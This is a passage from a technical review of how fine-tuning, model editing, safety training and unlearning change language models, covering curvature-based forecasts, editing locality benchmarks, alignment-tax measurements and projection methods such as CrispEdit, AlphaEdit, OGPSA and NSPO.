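Fine-tuning may leave some features of the loss landscape for safety intact. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the losses of six models on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. The correlations between the two sets of losses were 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful content, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 on the fine-tuning task and general instructions.

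They also mapped the loss of Llama-3 8B around its weights before and after fine-tuning, using 32 examples and a 20 × 20 grid along two directions chosen using gradients. They estimated the local curvature at each grid point and correlated the two maps. By their measure, the landscape changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. They infer that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential regions of the weights without erasing it.

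Correlation ignores scale, however. If fine-tuning made the loss landscape for harmful content ten times steeper everywhere, the measured difference would be zero. It would also be zero if fine-tuning inverted the landscape, because the measure uses the absolute value of the correlation. The preserved shape is therefore compatible with the 11-fold increase that Guo and colleagues found. Forecasting how much damage an update will do requires the scale as well as the shape. A high correlation between losses also doesn't show that a model still refuses, since the loss on every harmful answer could fall by the same amount without changing the correlation.

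Repair experiments give more direct evidence that fine-tuning often hides refusals without destroying them. Guo and colleagues restored their models' refusals with only 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary ones. For the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, starting each answer with an apology cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. Bach and colleagues used curvature in their repair, which raised the loss on harmful content while limiting weight changes in directions that mattered to the new task. This cut the share of harmful responses from the three models they repaired to between 0% and 3%.

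At least one model seems to have lost more than its refusals. Hossain and colleagues report that harmless fine-tuning eliminated Granite Guardian's refusals and also destroyed the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts in the model's internal activity. A measure of how closely that activity resembled the original model's fell to zero.

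## Locality in model editing

Model editing is a more controlled setting for studying side effects than safety training. Each edit has one stated goal, such as changing which employer a model names for some person, so almost any other change is a side effect. Several editing methods limit these changes with constraints closely related to curvature, and one, CrispEdit, uses the Gauss-Newton matrix directly.

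### How an edit works

The dominant approach, called locate-then-edit, starts with causal tracing, in which researchers intervene in a model's internal activity to find where it most affects the answer to a factual question. In 2022, Meng and colleagues found that the answer depends heavily on a few MLP layers in the middle of the network, which they interpret as a lookup table. The first part of each layer turns the subject's name into a list of numbers k, called a key. The second part multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to produce a value Wk that carries facts about the subject.

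Their editing method, ROME, changes W so that one key produces a new value v. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the update in a simplified form:

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / kᵀk.

With this update, (W + Δ)k is exactly v, and the value for any other key k′ changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by kᵀk′/kᵀk. The side effect on k′ therefore depends on how similar it is to k. If k′ is perpendicular to k, its value does not change. If k′ has the same length as k and lies at 60 degrees to it, its value shifts half as much as the edited one.

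MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, makes thousands of edits at once and spreads them over several layers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write its objective as minimizing

Σ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ‖Δkⱼ‖².

The first sum covers the edits, each with a key kᵢ and a target value mᵢ. The second covers keys from other text, such as Wikipedia, and penalizes any change in their values. (Suresh and Hariharan describe MEMIT as having no such penalty.) MEMIT's penalty is close to a K-FAC forecast. Replacing K-FAC's matrix for the output gradients, S, with the identity matrix gives it, up to a constant. MEMIT therefore weights all changes in the layer's output equally.

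AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the penalty with a strict rule. It collects keys from text that the edit should not affect and allows only updates Δ that satisfy Δk = 0 for every such key k. The layer's output for that text then stays the same, however large the update. But keys from varied text have at least a little activity in nearly every direction, so the rule would leave almost no room for edits. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions with very little activity as if they had none and allows edits there, which makes the guarantee approximate.

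Suresh and Hariharan largely reproduced AlphaEdit's published results with 2,000 edits. When they continued to 10,000, performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Editing on this scale also lowered scores on general tests and damaged the models' refusals.

### Where facts are stored and where edits work

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, was a poor guide to which layer to edit. Researchers had often confirmed a location by editing there and checking that the answer changed. Hase and colleagues argue that this check doesn't show that edits work better where the tracing signal is stronger, or that editing another layer would work less well.

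Locate-then-edit methods usually change layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Ikram and colleagues later used CrispEdit to fine-tune layers 19 to 23 of the same model, and more of their edits succeeded than with AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method. This suggests that finding where a model stores a fact may not identify the best layers to edit. Curvature could mislead in a similar way because it is also measured on the unedited model, and knowing which weights a behavior depends on is not enough to predict what a particular change to them will do.

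### How researchers score locality

One common test of locality uses neighboring prompts. Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers then prompt the model about someone else who works at the Illinois institute, and the model passes if it still gives that institute a higher probability than MIT. CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for editing experiments, uses this test. ZsRE, a set of factual questions, instead comes with unrelated questions and reference answers. Researchers also run general benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU to catch broader damage.

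Ripple effects complicate the scoring because an edit should change some other answers too. If an edit changes Humphrey's employer to MIT, the model's answer about which state he works in should change to Massachusetts. Researchers call this portability. A forecast made with the Fisher matrix would count the correct new answer as damage, so the reference data has to exclude questions whose answers should change.

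Liu and colleagues tested whether the usual scores respond to real changes in a model. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, varying the strength λ of the penalty on side effects. They compared these scores with two direct measures of change in the model's prediction of the first token after each question: the KL divergence and how often the most likely token stayed the same.

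| Penalty strength λ | Neighboring prompts passed (%) | Reference answers matched (%) | KL divergence | Same most likely token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 89.3 | 21.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 22.2 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| 15,000 (usual value) | 87.7 | 23.4 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 23.0 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

Between the strongest and weakest penalties, the KL divergence rose 37-fold, but the score on neighboring prompts fell by less than three points. That test is easy to pass because the model fails only if it assigns a higher probability to one particular wrong answer than to the correct one. Requiring the model to match the reference answer is too strict, since "MIT" counts as wrong when the reference gives the full name. The reference can also differ from the model's answer before editing. On ZsRE, Llama's original answers agreed with the references for only about a third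 of the locality questions.

The KL divergence is also a natural measure for testing a curvature forecast, because ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates it. By this measure, AlphaEdit caused more change than MEMIT on the same edits (0.63 against 0.43), although their scores on neighboring prompts were almost equal.

### Supplied answers and free generation

Many editing papers score answers with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct beginning of the answer at every step. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and the model's first word would be "Albert". That word is marked wrong, and the model predicts the next word from "Wilhelm" instead. It may then easily produce "Conrad" and "Röntgen" and score two out of three. In free generation, it would have to continue from "Albert", and the whole answer would be wrong.

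Teacher forcing also stops the answer at the correct length, which hides whatever the model would have written next. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that edited models often kept repeating the answer or added false statements. They tested six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7B-chat had originally answered wrongly. An average of 38.5% of the edits succeeded in free generation, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

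They then measured the effect of each cause separately in Llama-3-8B. For MEMIT, with an instruction before each question, withholding the correct beginning of the answer lowered the share of matching tokens from 90.7% to 78.6%. Letting the model end its own answers lowered the share judged correct from 70.4% to 52.9%.

The usual scoring can exaggerate locality as well. Yang and colleagues used WISE, a method that stores edits in a separate memory, to make 1,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B. Locality was 74.3% under the usual scoring and 10.4% in free generation.

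Curvature forecasts share this weakness, because the standard loss for language models also measures how well a model predicts each word given the correct preceding words. A forecast could predict the loss perfectly and still not show that the model repeats itself endlessly when it generates text.

### CrispEdit's constraint

Ikram and colleagues set out editing as a constrained problem. CrispEdit should minimize the loss on the edits while keeping the change in a reference loss below a small tolerance ε. With the Bregman divergence as the measure of change, and a factor of ½ absorbed into ε, the problem becomes

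minimize L_edit(θ + Δ) subject to ΔᵀGΔ ≤ ε,

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix for the reference data. EWC uses a similar expression as a penalty, which a large enough gain on the new task can outweigh. Here it is a limit.

In practice, CrispEdit follows a simpler rule and moves the weights only in directions where G is nearly flat. It sorts the eigenvectors of G from steepest to flattest and takes the fewest, starting from the steepest, whose eigenvalues make up at least a chosen share, γ, of the total. At every training step, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along these directions. Suppose there are three directions with curvatures of 100, 8 and 2, and γ is 0.9. The first direction accounts for 91% of the total, so CrispEdit blocks only that one, and a gradient of (3, 2, 1) becomes (0, 2, 1).

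This rule doesn't limit the length of the update, so a long enough update can still exceed ε. The optimizer can also undo part of the projection. The published algorithm projects the gradient and then updates the weights, and Ikram and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step and can turn a projected step partly back toward the steep directions.

For a large model, CrispEdit replaces each layer's part of G with K-FAC's two small matrices, A for the layer's inputs and S for the gradients at its output. Each pairing of an eigenvector of A with an eigenvector of S gives one direction in weight space, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. CrispEdit projects the layer's gradient Q by calculating

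U_S((U_SᵀQU_A) ⊙ M)U_Aᵀ.

The columns of U_A and U_S are the eigenvectors of A and S. The inner multiplication rewrites the gradient in terms of the paired directions. The mask M has a 0 for each direction that is too steep and a 1 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The outer multiplication converts the result back into ordinary weights.

If A has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, and S has eigenvalues of 10 and 1, their products give four directions with curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1. With γ at 0.7, the mask blocks only the first. CrispEdit can still change how the layer responds to its most active input, as long as the change is in the output direction with the smaller eigenvalue.

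### Why AlphaEdit allows fewer updates

AlphaEdit restricts updates using only a layer's inputs. Ikram and colleagues prove that every update it allows in a layer is also flat under G. Let D be the change to the layer's weight matrix, Δ the same change written as a list, and aᵢ the layer's input for reference example i.

1. AlphaEdit requires Daᵢ = 0 for every reference example, so the layer's output doesn't change.
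2. The model's final scores then don't change either, so JᵢΔ = 0, where Jᵢ is the table of first derivatives of the scores.
3. The curvature along the update, ΔᵀGΔ, is a sum of terms (JᵢΔ)ᵀHᵢ(JᵢΔ), where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the scores. Every term is zero.
4. G has no negative curvature, so zero curvature along Δ implies that GΔ = 0.

The reverse is not true. If one of the layer's outputs has no effect on later layers, changing that output is harmless according to G, but AlphaEdit prevents it. CrispEdit can therefore have more room for edits.

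The proof applies to exactly flat directions in a single layer, whereas both methods use thresholds in practice. AlphaEdit's stricter rule, Daᵢ = 0, also has the advantage of preserving the model's answers on the reference examples however large the update is, while GΔ = 0 guarantees this only near the starting weights.

### Tests of CrispEdit

Ikram and colleagues first compared different matrices on LeNet-5, an image network small enough for them to compute the true Hessian. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, then fine-tuned it on clothing images while blocking weight changes in directions where the digit loss had high curvature. Over a wide range of γ, the Hessian gave the best trade-off between accuracy on digits and accuracy on clothing. The Gauss-Newton matrix was close behind, and K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to Gauss-Newton. The activation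 covariance, which uses only a layer's inputs, as AlphaEdit does, was not competitive.

The blocked directions were recomputed whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, because the old ones had become inaccurate. The comparison therefore supports K-FAC as a constraint that is updated during the run, but it doesn't show that curvature measured only at the start would have stayed accurate.

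For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the curvature was computed once, from Wikipedia text, and 3,000 ZsRE edits were made. An AI judge scored the edits using text the model generated freely.

| Method | Edits that succeeded (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 76.0 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 45.5 | 52.7 | 47.7 |
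| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 50.0 | 69.3 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuning one selected layer | 69.5 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 0.0 |

Ikram and colleagues used 200 questions per benchmark, so the GSM8K scores have a standard error of about three points. CrispEdit's apparent gain in math is therefore within the noise, but the losses with AlphaEdit and plain fine-tuning are not. After editing with MEMIT, the model scored 22.9% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing among four answers.

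Very little reference text was enough. In a separate test with γ at 0.9, GSM8K accuracy after editing was 57.5% with 10 Wikipedia samples and 75.0% with 100. Encyclopedic text helped protect math ability, which is encouraging and suggests that edits along directions with low curvature on general text mostly preserve common abilities.

However, the protection depends on the value of γ. With 3,000 CounterFact edits, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 increased GSM8K accuracy from 43.5% to 75.0%. Fine-tuning a single layer, which researchers had selected by trial, preserved these abilities just as well without using curvature. CrispEdit learned the edits better than that method did, and its advantage grew with the number of edits. With 10,000 edits, 77.4% succeeded with CrispEdit and 53.5% with single-layer fine-tuning.

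These results don't show that curvature can identify which behavior an unconstrained edit will break. Plain fine-tuning cut math scores by 23.5 points and instruction-following scores by 24.3 but left MMLU almost unchanged. A single matrix computed from Wikipedia gives one number for the whole update, so it can't predict these differences between benchmarks. Testing this would require computing ½ΔᵀGΔ for the plain fine-tuning update with a separate matrix for each benchmark, then checking whether math and instruction following had the highest forecasts. Ikram and colleagues didn't need this test because they wanted to prevent damage rather than predict it.

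CrispEdit protected related facts much less well than general abilities. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, the share of neighboring prompts that the model passed fell from 89.4% to 55.2%, a serious drop given how easy the test is to pass. The share after editing was 69.1% with AlphaEdit and 47.9% with plain fine-tuning. CrispEdit kept the GSM8K score at 76.5% in the same experiment, so general benchmarks alone would not have revealed the damage.

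### Directions that are rarely used

The main objection to relying on low curvature is that a direction with low average curvature can still strongly affect rare texts. Suppose that moving the weights in one direction affects only one text in 100,000, and the curvature for that text is 1,000. The average curvature is then 0.01. Another direction has a curvature of 1 for every text. By this average, the first direction looks 100 times safer, but the quadratic forecast predicts that a step of length 1 along it would raise the loss on the one affected text by 500.

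Earlier research had shown that the loss on a memorized example is unusually sharply curved. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out that the sharp directions differ from one example to the next, so their curvature nearly vanishes when the loss is averaged over many examples. Directions that many examples share remain sharply curved.

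To test this, they used K-FAC on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training data to split weight matrices in OLMo-2-7B into components. In three late MLP layers, they deleted the flattest components and kept those that accounted for 60% of the total curvature. The model almost completely lost the ability to recite memorized passages, and its other abilities declined very unevenly.

| Ability | Before (%) | After (%) |
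|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

The damage to math was partly in the arithmetic itself. On one GSM8K problem, the model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model for naming companies' chief executives, but hardly changed for common facts such as a country's largest city.

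Merullo and colleagues also compared how strongly four tasks activated the steep and flat components. Simple arithmetic and trivia resembled memorized text, while the two tasks that survived the deletion resembled ordinary text. This comparison comes closer than CrispEdit to identifying which abilities are at risk, but it requires the model's activity on each task as well as the average curvature. It covers only four tasks, and the researchers chose the deletion themselves, so they didn't have to predict an update.

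The drop in GSM8K does not necessarily contradict CrispEdit's results, in which math performance survived changes to flat directions. The experiments used different models, and deleting a component is a much more drastic change than adding a limited update to it. The deletion also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, so the flat components together mattered for average text too. Merullo and colleagues caution that they can only speculate about why arithmetic is so fragile. The flat components may contain precise mechanisms for calculation, not just memorized answers. K-FAC's estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may also be unreliable.

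The same problem could affect refusals of harmful requests, since Wikipedia contains few of them. A developer who wanted CrispEdit to protect refusals would have to add examples of them to the reference data.

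## The alignment tax, predicted and measured

Training a model to be safer also affects its other abilities. The loss in those abilities, called the alignment tax, varies widely, even between abilities within a single run, and is sometimes negative, meaning that an ability improves. Researchers have measured the tax many times and proposed mathematical theories of it, but no published study appears to have computed a curvature forecast before a safety run and compared it with the benchmark changes that followed.

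### Early losses in InstructGPT

Some early measurements come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then used reinforcement learning to favor the kinds of answers that the contractors ranked highest. In a second version, they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The table shows scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights.

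| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

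The tax was large on reading and translation, small on HellaSwag and negative on RTE. Adding pretraining text recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation but little of the loss on DROP. Most of the DROP loss came in the first stage, when fine-tuning on the contractors' answers lowered the score to 15.8.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to prevent the losses in a smaller model by strengthening the penalty on KL divergence from the original GPT-3, but even 100 times the default strength didn't fix them. The penalty limits changes in the model's answers to customers' prompts, so in curvature terms it corresponds to a Fisher matrix for those prompts. It probably failed because these answers can change little while answers to reading tests change a lot.

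### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models, each with about 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They compared two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every question with the same kind of short thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought. GPQA, the capability test in the table, is a set of graduate-level science questions.

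| Model | Safety data | GPQA before (%) | GPQA after (%) | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 58.6 | 35.4 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 58.6 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | DirectRefusal | 55.6 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | SafeChain | 55.6 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 42.1 |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 49.5 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 1.2 |
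| LIMO | SafeChain | 49.5 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

s1.1's average score on GPQA and two math tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after fine-tuning on DirectRefusal and to 56.3% after fine-tuning on SafeChain. The DirectRefusal score is below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. DirectRefusal may have taught the model to stop thinking early, in which case part of the drop reflects a change in habit rather than lost ability.

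Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable in this kind of training. But LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain without becoming any safer, so safety gains alone don't explain the tax. DeepSeek lost only one point, or about two questions, with the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did less harm to DeepSeek because its answers came from a related DeepSeek model.

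Some definitions of the tax don't allow negative values. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models to be safe, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no drop. A forecast needs to predict the signed change, because a developer would also want to know about improvements.

### Counting questions lost and gained

Harmon and colleagues count both the questions a model starts answering correctly after training and those it stops answering correctly. If it starts answering 5% of a test's questions correctly and stops answering 15% correctly, accuracy falls by 10 points, though 20% of the results have changed.

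Some of these changes are luck. Suppose each question has k options and a model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random. Wrong guesses are then k − 1 times as common as right ones, so if accuracy before training is a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. If accuracy afterwards is b, the share of questions lost by chance is about

(1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

For a drop from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, the formula gives a correction of 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2 percentage points. Harmon and colleagues use this example and report that the correction reduces the raw loss from 10 points to about 6, but their formula gives 8. The formula also assumes that the model guesses afresh after training. If it tends to repeat its earlier guesses, the correction is too large.

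The same correction applies to gains, so the net change stays the same but the total number of changed answers falls. Since the KL divergence also counts improvements, it should track this total more closely than it tracks the change in the average.

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses in most subjects and substantial gains in math. The losses were largest in culture and factual knowledge. Reasoning training that started from base models (models with only pretraining) produced a similar pattern with larger gains. Models trained heavily on code reasoning lost much more and gained little, though part of that loss occurred because some answered with a number where the test expected a letter.

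Most of this training was meant to make models more useful rather than safer, so the results describe the alignment tax only in a broad sense. Harmon and colleagues could not explain the losses from large-scale reasoning training by the starting model, the amount of data or the model's size. Averaging old and new weights didn't reliably help, though it did in Abro and Tahir's experiment with Qwen.

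### The most safety for a given loss

One can use curvature to calculate how much safety an update could add for a given amount of damage. Let g be the gradient of a safety score with respect to the weights, so that a small update Δ improves safety by about gᵀΔ. Let F be the Fisher matrix for data that represent a capability. The problem is then to

maximize gᵀΔ subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable KL divergence on the capability data.

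1. At the best update, no small move along the limit can increase the gain. The gradient of the gain must therefore point the same way as the gradient of the limit, so g = μFΔ for some positive number μ.
2. Solving for the update gives Δ = F⁻¹g/μ.
3. The best update uses the whole allowance. Inserting it into ½ΔᵀFΔ = ε gives μ = √(gᵀF⁻¹g/2ε).
4. The safety gain gᵀΔ is gᵀF⁻¹g/μ, which equals √(2ε·gᵀF⁻¹g).

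Because of the square root, doubling the safety gain quadruples the damage, so the first small improvements are almost free.

Suppose a model has two weights, F has curvatures of 100 and 1 along them, and ε is 0.01. The largest gain is 0.014 if safety depends only on the first weight, with g = (1, 0), and 0.14 if it depends only on the second, with g = (0, 1). If both weights matter equally and g = (1, 1), the best update gains 0.142, while a step straight along g gains only 0.028 for the same damage. The straight step would have to do 25 times as much damage to gain 0.142.

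Ordinary safety training doesn't multiply its gradient by F⁻¹, so the formula gives the least possible damage rather than a forecast of the actual damage. When g points along directions in which F is close to zero, the formula also predicts enormous gains from updates far too long for the quadratic approximation to hold. Since every change in the model's answers counts as damage under F, the formula can't produce a negative tax.

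In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra and colleagues also derive a closed-form "alignment tax", but with the roles reversed. They limit the damage to alignment while the model learns a new task, so F comes from alignment data and g from the task. With these substitutions, the derivation above gives the most progress on the task that the limit allows. Their tax is the task performance that a developer gives up to stay within the limit, rather than an ability lost through safety training. They predicted damage to alignment very accurately across 30 tasks, but this doesn't show that F can be used to predict a loss of math or reading ability.

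### A theory based on one angle

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) describes the trade-off with a single angle. The theory concerns a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, rather than its weights. At a given layer, the theory assumes that safety corresponds to one direction v and a capability to another direction c, both of length 1. Training shifts the activations by a vector δ of length at most B. The safety gain is s = vᵀδ and the change in capability is q = cᵀδ.

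Only the part of δ in the plane of v and c affects either quantity. If the first axis of that plane points along v and the angle between v and c is α, then s = δ₁ and q = δ₁ cos α + δ₂ sin α. Solving the second equation for δ₂ and applying the limit δ₁² + δ₂² ≤ B² gives the largest safety gain for each value of q:

s = q cos α + sin α √(B² − q²).

The table shows three cases with B set to 1.

| Angle between safety and capability | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change when safety gain is largest | Young's tax rate |
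|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

For one capability, Young defines the tax rate as cos²α, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is the same at 60°, where pursuing safety improves the capability, as at 120°, where it harms it. Young writes that a rate of 1 means any safety gain requires a capability loss, but this is true only if the two directions are opposite. If they are the same, both improve together. The rate therefore measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, and predicting whether the capability will improve or decline also requires the sign of cos α.

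The theory makes predictions that researchers could test before any safety training by measuring the angle for each capability. It also implies that part of the tax should shrink as models grow, because unrelated directions overlap less in a larger space. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 100 unrelated capabilities would contribute a tax rate of about 0.02. Young discusses earlier experiments that fit the theory but doesn't count them as evidence, because many other theories would fit them too.

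Curvature enters through the limit B, which Young derives from a KL penalty by assuming that the Fisher matrix F has the same curvature in every direction. Without that assumption, the largest possible safety gain is B√(vᵀF⁻¹v), the same form as the result for weights. But this F measures the total change in the model's answers as the activations shift, and capability is still linear in δ. The theory also assumes a single activation shift, while a weight update shifts the activations differently for every text, so a developer can't simply insert a planned weight update into it.

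### Projecting safety updates

Two methods reduce the tax by removing part of each safety update. The first, OGPSA, uses only gradients. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute the gradient of the loss on small sets of data about helpfulness and truthfulness. They then subtract the part of each safety gradient that lies along these reference gradients. To first order, the remaining step leaves the reference losses unchanged. Because the reference gradients change during training, the method recomputes them every few steps.

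The experiments tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 safety examples. Training began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better on every test in the table, and the last two tests measure safety.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, OGPSA | Llama before | Llama, ordinary | Llama, OGPSA |
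|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |

Ordinary safety training reduced Qwen's correct answers on SimpleQA by 84% but lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. OGPSA almost fully prevented Qwen's losses on SimpleQA and IFEval, though its MMLU score fell slightly more than with ordinary training. For Llama, OGPSA prevented only 60% of the IFEval loss. Llama's WildChat score was almost 14 points lower than with ordinary training, so part of the benefit may come from weaker safety training.

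The effect of projection depended on the reference data. In a test on Qwen with DPO alone, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.3 to 1.6 without projection. Projection using only the helpfulness gradient gave 1.9, and projection using only the truthfulness gradient gave 3.2.

Curvature matters for forecasting even though OGPSA works without second-order information. After an update Δ, the gradient of a reference loss changes from g to about g + HΔ, so recomputing it captures the effect of curvature without computing the Hessian H. A forecaster can't do this, because the later weights don't exist yet. When Sun and colleagues computed the reference gradients only once, at the start of the DPO run, the SimpleQA score ended at 1.5, no better than without projection. When they recomputed the gradients every five steps, it ended at 3.4.

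The second method, NSPO, applies AlphaEdit's projection to safety training, so it allows updates only in directions along which a layer's inputs are almost zero. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) find these directions from KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the layer's inputs for 1,000 general examples. Reinforcement learning trains the model to give answers that a second model rates as safer.

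NSPO uses curvature information, though the NSPO paper describes it differently. KKᵀ is, up to a constant, the matrix A that K-FAC uses for a layer's inputs. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) makes the connection explicit for models with frozen features, where forgetting is exactly ½ΔᵀΣΔ and Σ describes the old task's inputs.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, NSPO | Llama before | Llama, NSPO |
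|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (% harmful answers) | 13.8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| SORRY-Bench (% harmful answers) | 41.9 | 19.5 | 34.2 | 16.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| MMLU | 71.7 | 71.7 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 94.4 | 94.3 | 96.2 | 93.2 |

Niu and colleagues report a maximum capability loss of 2.67%, but Llama's AlpacaEval score fell by 2.9 points. Young suggests that the larger losses occurred on math and coding tasks whose directions are closer to the safety direction, but Llama's scores on those tasks changed by less than one point, and its largest loss was in following instructions.

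The most useful comparison keeps the reinforcement learning method the same. Without any constraint, the models became safe but lost general ability. A KL penalty preserved their abilities but made the safety training much less effective, while NSPO largely achieved both. In a t-SNE plot, which doesn't reliably preserve distances, NSPO also appeared to move the weights further than either alternative. If it did, that would suggest that the direction of the weight change mattered more than its size.

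NSPO computes its projection once and still works, whereas OGPSA failed with a fixed projection, plausibly because OGPSA blocks only two directions in the whole model, while NSPO blocks every direction in which a layer's inputs are noticeably active. NSPO's protection, like AlphaEdit's, depends little on the length of the update. NSPO's success with a fixed projection is encouraging for forecasts based on the starting model's curvature, but NSPO and OGPSA differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

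### Collateral damage from unlearning

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as how to exploit software vulnerabilities, while keeping everything else. The closest published work to a forecast of the alignment tax is an unlearning paper, *PreUnlearn*. In it, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to use the texts alone, without curvature, to predict the damage.

They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and assembled 100 sets of 50 passages to unlearn. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then measured how much perplexity rose on other passages. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the chosen passages worse, Llama's perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the target passages, 3.8-fold on others about the same topic and 2.4-fold on different topics. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6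 and 2.9 points, respectively.

Su and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict the damage, using 80 features such as text length and the similarity of the two sets of passages. The best of these models explained 58% to 89% of the variation in damage on a topic excluded from training, depending on the language model and unlearning method. The distance between the two sets' average embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) was the strongest single predictor.

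It is less clear how well the method ranks the damage. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for one unlearning method, UNDIAL, on both language models. But in a later comparison with the same evaluation procedure, the correlation for UNDIAL on Llama is 0.59. Using only the distance and similarity between the average embeddings gave 0.60, so the other features added nothing in that case.

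The method also must be trained on many finished unlearning runs, which a curvature forecast would not need. And it predicts damage only relative to how thoroughly the model forgets the target passages, which a developer doesn't know beforehand. Still, it is a baseline that a curvature forecast should beat, because comparing texts takes very little computation.

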